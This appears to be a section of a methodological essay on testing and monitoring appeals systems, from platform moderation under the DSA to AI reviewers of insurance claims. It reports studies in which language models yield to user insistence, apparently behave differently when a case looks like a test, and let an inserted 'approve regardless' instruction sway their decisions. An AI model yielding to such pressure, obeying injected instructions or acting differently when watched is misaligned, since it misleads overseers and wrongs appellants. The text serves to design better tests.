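Fees also affect which cases reach review. In a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec, outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate, but complainants had to pay a fee that was refunded if they won. Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group for platforms, explain that the first draft of the DSA followed this model. The final law allows only a nominal fee, and competition between the review bodies has pushed it to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary dropped a fee of about €10 in March 2026.

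Reversal rates can therefore change while moderation stays the same. At the end of November 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify appeals and reports of illegal content within four months, according to CEO Magazine Poland's *Meta to Simplify Facebook and Instagram Scam Reports Under EU DSA* (2026). Easier appeals bring in both good and bad cases, so Meta's reversal rate could rise or fall even if its first decisions are as accurate as before.

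A perfectly random sample of appeals would not solve the problem that two reviewers can read the same rule differently. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision fits the platform's policies, taking human rights into account. A moderator who correctly follows the platform's internal guidance may still reach a different result than the Centre.

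The reviewer may also answer a different question from the one the user asked. In March 2026 a media organisation complained about a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The organisation cited TikTok's misinformation policy, but the Centre decided that the video broke the policy on AI-generated content. The result counts as a reversal, although TikTok's reviewers may never have considered that policy.

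Reversal rates are more informative when they cover both removals and decisions to leave content up under the same rule. For restricted goods and services, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave content up. This suggests that, by the Centre's reading, platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech. The selection of cases could still explain part of the pattern, but a platform could use these figures to decide where to look for mistakes first.

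### Two systems that both reverse 30%

Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals, 300 of them against wrong decisions. On each platform, 400 of the appeals contain a new document or point to a specific mistake, including 240 of the 300 justified ones. Forty percent of appellants write three times or more, whether or not they have a good case.

The first platform checks what appellants send. It reverses 260 of the 400 decisions where the appellant sent something that can be checked, and 40 of the other 600. Of these 300 reversals, 255 are right. The second platform ignores what appellants send. It reverses 75% of decisions where the appellant writes at least three times, and none of the others. It also makes 300 reversals, but only 90 are right.

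| | Checks the evidence | Yields to persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| With a new document or specific mistake | 65% | 30% |
| Without either | 7% | 30% |
| Appellant wrote once or twice | 30% | 0% |
| Appellant wrote three times or more | 30% | 75% |
| Reversals that were right | 85% | 30% |
| Refusals that were wrong | 6% | 30% |
| Errors afterwards (300 before) | 90 | 420 |

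The second platform would have made fewer mistakes if it had rejected every appeal, but a regulator who saw only the reversal rates could not distinguish it from the first.

As the other rows show, the regulator would need the platform to record the ground for each appeal, whether the person sent new evidence and how many times they had tried, and then to publish the reversal rate for each group. None of the totals above is broken down this way. Even with that breakdown, a higher reversal rate on third attempts than on first attempts wouldn't necessarily mean that the system yields to pressure, because some people find the decisive document only after a first refusal. The useful comparison is between repeated appeals that added something new and repeated appeals that didn't.

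To fill in the two rows on whether the decisions were right, somebody has to decide a random sample of cases again without knowing the earlier outcomes. The sample has to include refusals as well as reversals, because the second platform's refusals were no more reliable than its first decisions. If it also includes decisions that nobody appealed, the platform can directly estimate its error rate and how many of the people it wronged never appealed.

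## Testing an appeals system

Re-deciding a sample of real appeals shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether evidence or tone influenced the reviewer, because appellants choose both. To separate their effects, an operator has to write its own test appeals and change one thing at a time.

The operator needs cases for which experts have determined the right outcome, and the initial decision must be wrong in half of them. Each case then gets appeals that vary in content (nothing new, valid evidence or an irrelevant document) and manner (calm, angry, repeated or eloquent), giving twelve combinations.

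### One claim, twelve appeals

Suppose a health insurer pays for specialist visits only if a family doctor referred the patient first. A patient saw a knee specialist on 10 March, and the insurer refused the claim because it had no referral on file. The doctor had written one on 3 March, so the refusal was wrong.

| Appeal contains | Calm | Angry | Repeated | Eloquent | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
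| Nothing new | Asks for another look | Calls the staff useless | Asks three times | Pleads for fairness in polished prose | Uphold, or ask for the referral |
| The referral of 3 March | Attaches it politely | Attaches it with the insult | Attaches it each time | Attaches it to the polished letter | Reverse |
| A receipt for the visit | Attaches it politely | Attaches it with the insult | Attaches it each time | Attaches it to the polished letter | Uphold, or ask for the referral |

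The right response is the same across each row. In the first and third rows the refusal was wrong, but the reviewer has no evidence of that, so a reviewer who reversed it would be right only by luck. The operator should therefore calculate the correction rate from the second row.

The case also needs a second version in which the refusal was right. In this version, the doctor wrote the referral on 17 March, a week after the visit, and the patient attaches that referral. All twelve appeals should fail. This test catches a reviewer that reverses the refusal whenever it sees a document called a referral, and it lets testers measure the corruption rate.

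A model asked to rewrite an appeal in another tone can change the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite complaints to the US consumer finance regulator in 36 styles and told them to preserve every fact. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals, and one flagged a material change in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. It is safer to paste the same sentence about the referral into every version and vary only the text around it.

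The calm version of the appeal also has to be neutral. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied evidence and pressure independently in 36 scenarios, using small models. On a scale from −1 to 1, pressure moved the actions that Qwen3-8B recommended by 0.26 compared with a neutral message, but by −0.04 compared with a message that encouraged attention to the evidence. A calm appeal that asks the reviewer to weigh the facts carefully would distort the comparison in the same way.

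### Reading the grid

Suppose a reviewer reverses these shares of a large number of wrong refusals:

| Appeal contains | Calm | Angry | Repeated | Eloquent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4% | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Valid referral | 90% | 70% | 88% | 92% |
| Irrelevant receipt | 7% | 8% | 18% | 21% |

Within each column, the manner of the appeal is the same and only the evidence changes. For calm appeals, the referral raises the reversal rate by 86 points. The effect of manner appears along each row, where the evidence is the same. When there is nothing new, anger raises the rate by 2 points and repetition raises it by 11.

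To find out whether manner decides if the reviewer notices the evidence, the operator compares the effect of the referral in two columns:

$$\underbrace{(70-6)}_{\text{angry}} - \underbrace{(90-4)}_{\text{calm}} = -22 \text{ points}$$

Anger barely changed the success rate for people without evidence, but it lowered the rate for people with a valid referral by 20 points. Averaging each column would hide most of this effect, because angry appeals succeeded 28% of the time overall and calm ones 34%, a gap of only 6 points. Eloquence added 5 points when an appeal contained nothing new and 14 when it included an irrelevant receipt, so good prose made an irrelevant document look relevant.

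The operator should also count changes in both directions, because a system told to resist pressure may start to penalise people for insisting. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B to resist pressure, its probability estimates moved 9 points less, on average, in the direction the pressure favoured. But counting movement in both directions, pressure changed the estimates by 7 points more, because the model had started to move them the other way.

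The test should require the same type of output as the live system. When Qwen3-8B had to support or oppose a claim, evidence shifted its position about three times as much as pressure did. When it had to recommend an action in the same scenarios, pressure shifted its recommendations, but evidence had no clear effect.

### Clumsy and second-language writing

A reviewer trained not to be swayed by eloquence may start to distrust good writing, or may keep rewarding it and mark down everyone else. The grid therefore needs more columns for plain, clumsy and second-language writing. A valid referral should succeed equally often in all of them.

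Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found large penalties for style in essay marking. They rewrote 20 good essays to include grammar mistakes, informal language or second-language phrasing, and told two older open-weight models to ignore style. Llama 3.3 70B still took off 1.35 marks out of 10 for second-language phrasing and 1.90 for informal language. Qwen 2.5 72B took off 0.90 and 1.20. The same changes made little difference in mathematics and programming. Some of the essay penalty may be fair, since casual wording can make an argument less clear. But the contrast suggests that style will matter less when a reviewer checks the date on a referral than when it judges a long argument.

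The bias can also favour writers. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human markers towards writers from all four language groups studied, especially Germans.

Testers can't rely on a model's stated reasons to reveal what influenced its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications written in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with language errors, but mentioned the language in only about 1% of its explanations.

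Priest found much smaller differences between groups. Three AI systems decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Complaints written in an older, college-educated or wealthier style did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions on whether to award money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system, and an operator who compared only group averages would miss this.

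Priest also tested a remedy similar to the neutral statement proposed earlier for intake. GPT-4o mini rewrote 500 complaints in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o mini's own education and wealth gaps by about 90% and kept nearly all its sensitivity to facts. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it did not make individual decisions measurably more stable. Intake therefore needs its own test with the reviewer the operator uses.

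### How many cases it takes

Suppose the operator wants to know whether anger raises the corruption rate from 5% to 8%. By the usual standards, the test should report a difference by mistake only 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance), and should detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (80% power). These standards correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of cases per group:

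$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times 0.95 + 0.08\times 0.92)}{(0.08-0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

The operator would need 1,055 calm appeals and 1,055 angry ones, all against correct decisions, because only correct decisions can be corrupted. If half the initial decisions are wrong, the operator would need 2,110 cases per group to get that many correct ones.

Using the same cases in both tones usually takes fewer. Some cases are hard and others easy, and with separate groups this variation blurs the comparison. With pairs it cancels out, and only the cases where the two outcomes differ matter. Suppose the reviewer wrongly reverses 4% of cases in both tones, 1% only when the appeal is calm and 4% only when it is angry. The rates are still 5% and 8%, but the outcomes differ in only 5% of pairs. The number of pairs needed is then about

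$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.05}{0.03^2} \approx 435,$$

or 870 decisions instead of 2,110. The saving in decisions disappears if the outcomes in the two tones are unrelated, as they would be for a reviewer that reverses at random.

The operator should also submit some identical appeals twice to see how much of the difference in outcomes is noise. One of Priest's systems changed the type of remedy 2.5% of the time when it was given the same text again. Repeated runs can't replace new cases, though, because even a thousand runs of the knee claim would show only how the reviewer handles that claim.

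### What published tests have found

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used a design close to this grid. They tested eight models on nine cases, three each on grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. They added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length, written in fluent or fragmented prose. In a third version, they changed a fact that should change the decision.

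The emotional stories changed the approval rate by only 0.1 points on average, and 2.9% of matched pairs got different decisions. The models responded correctly to the changed fact 82% of the time, but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals, which depended on what counted as adequate documentation. Failure to use evidence was therefore a far bigger problem than emotion in these cases. However, each story appeared only once, as part of a file, and nobody argued with the models. The models were also easy to manipulate by inserting an instruction to approve regardless, which raised approvals by 51 points.

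*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best benchmark for testing how current models respond to both pressure and evidence in arguments that continue over several messages. It used a simulated user that sent five messages to each of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and adapted to their replies. A model judge then checked the conversations against a list of rules. In the 390 scenarios on sycophancy, the models gave up a supported position because of insistence, distress or status 33% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 46%. They always updated when the user supplied good evidence.

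An instruction to put accuracy first reduced yielding to 5%, and there were still no failures to update. It also made the replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or circumstances in 42% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this problem but left more sycophancy.

The perfect score on evidence offers limited reassurance. Only about 54 scenarios per model tested that rule, so a model that fails 5% of the time could still have scored perfectly. The evidence may also have been too easy to recognise, since Claude Opus 5 rarely followed even a trustworthy source in tests by Shapira and colleagues. An appeals test should include documents that are hard to read or settle only part of the dispute. It should also continue past the first reply, because 94% of the sycophantic failures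 in FIGS came later.

He et al. compared nine earlier tests and found none that put user pressure and conflicting information in the same message. Their own test does, but it uses only questions the model first answered correctly, so it can't measure how often a model corrects its mistakes.

### Monitoring a live system

Once the system is running, staff should regularly carry out the blind re-review proposed in the previous section. They should also not know how many times the person wrote.

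*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports one such check. An AI examiner gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts at a chat-based exam. A second model, given only the transcript and the marking rules, gave it to 2, and agreed with the examiner's grade 35% of the time. The examiner had marked turn by turn, and seems to have given too much credit for answers drawn out by detailed follow-up questions. But the second grader was a different model and also read the whole transcript at once, so the check could not isolate the cause of the disagreement. An operator should first repeat the review with the same model, then test a different model separately.

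Reviewing a sample of decisions doesn't by itself improve them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites research that found these reviews had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a check that needs no sample. If a platform reverses removals on the original evidence, it concedes that they were wrong, so these reversals set a minimum for its errors. Let $D$ be the number of removals, $R$ the number reversed, $\varepsilon$ the largest plausible share of those reversals that were themselves mistaken, and $b$ the error rate the platform promised not to exceed. It has missed its target if

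$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D} > b.$$

A platform with a million removals, 47,000 reversals and a 3% target has missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken. This test can give a false alarm if the reviewer yields to pressure, but not because few people appeal. In the earlier example of a platform that gave in to persistence, 70% of reversals were wrong. Re-deciding a blind sample of successful appeals provides an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a fall in reversals is never an improvement in itself, since a platform can achieve it by granting fewer appeals.

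The operator can break down outcomes by number of attempts and by whether the user added new material, as proposed earlier. It can also isolate the effect of tone by copying closed appeals, changing only their tone and running the copies through the system, which affects no one. Real appeals sometimes allow similar comparisons, for example when hundreds of users post the same video and appeal in different ways.

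An alarm can alert staff when more appeals than usual succeed without new evidence. Suppose 2,000 appeals a week contain no new document or specific argument, and 7% of them, or 140, normally succeed. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 175. If more than 175 succeed, staff should re-decide a sample of them. The system should not tighten the rules automatically, because a faulty update may have caused many wrong initial decisions. A second alarm should alert staff when the success rate falls for appeals whose documents passed verification.

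### Why laboratory results may not carry over

A reviewer that reduces errors in a test where half the initial decisions are wrong can still add errors when most initial decisions are right. Such a test overstates the reviewer's benefit, so the operator has to recalculate the result using the share of initial decisions that are wrong in actual use.

Cases with settled answers are also easier than many real ones, so the test should include some on which the experts disagreed. Scripted anger puts less pressure on the reviewer than an opponent who adapts, so the "repeated" column should include a version in which another model attacks the reviewer's latest reasoning, as in *Jagged Judges*, or keeps arguing for up to 25 turns, as in *SPINE*.

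A model may also follow the rules more carefully when an appeal looks like a test. Twelve tidy letters from invented patients about the same knee are easy to recognise. The operator can make the test harder to spot by adapting closed cases, keeping their typing errors and irrelevant attachments, and sending them through the normal intake process among live appeals. It should then compare the results with the blind re-review of similar real cases. If the corruption rate is 3% in the test and 9% in live cases, the operator should act on the live figure, whether or not the model's output mentioned a test.

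The operator should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the rules change. It should also keep some cases that nobody uses to adjust the system, because a reviewer tuned on the knee claim will eventually get that claim right, even if it still gets others wrong.
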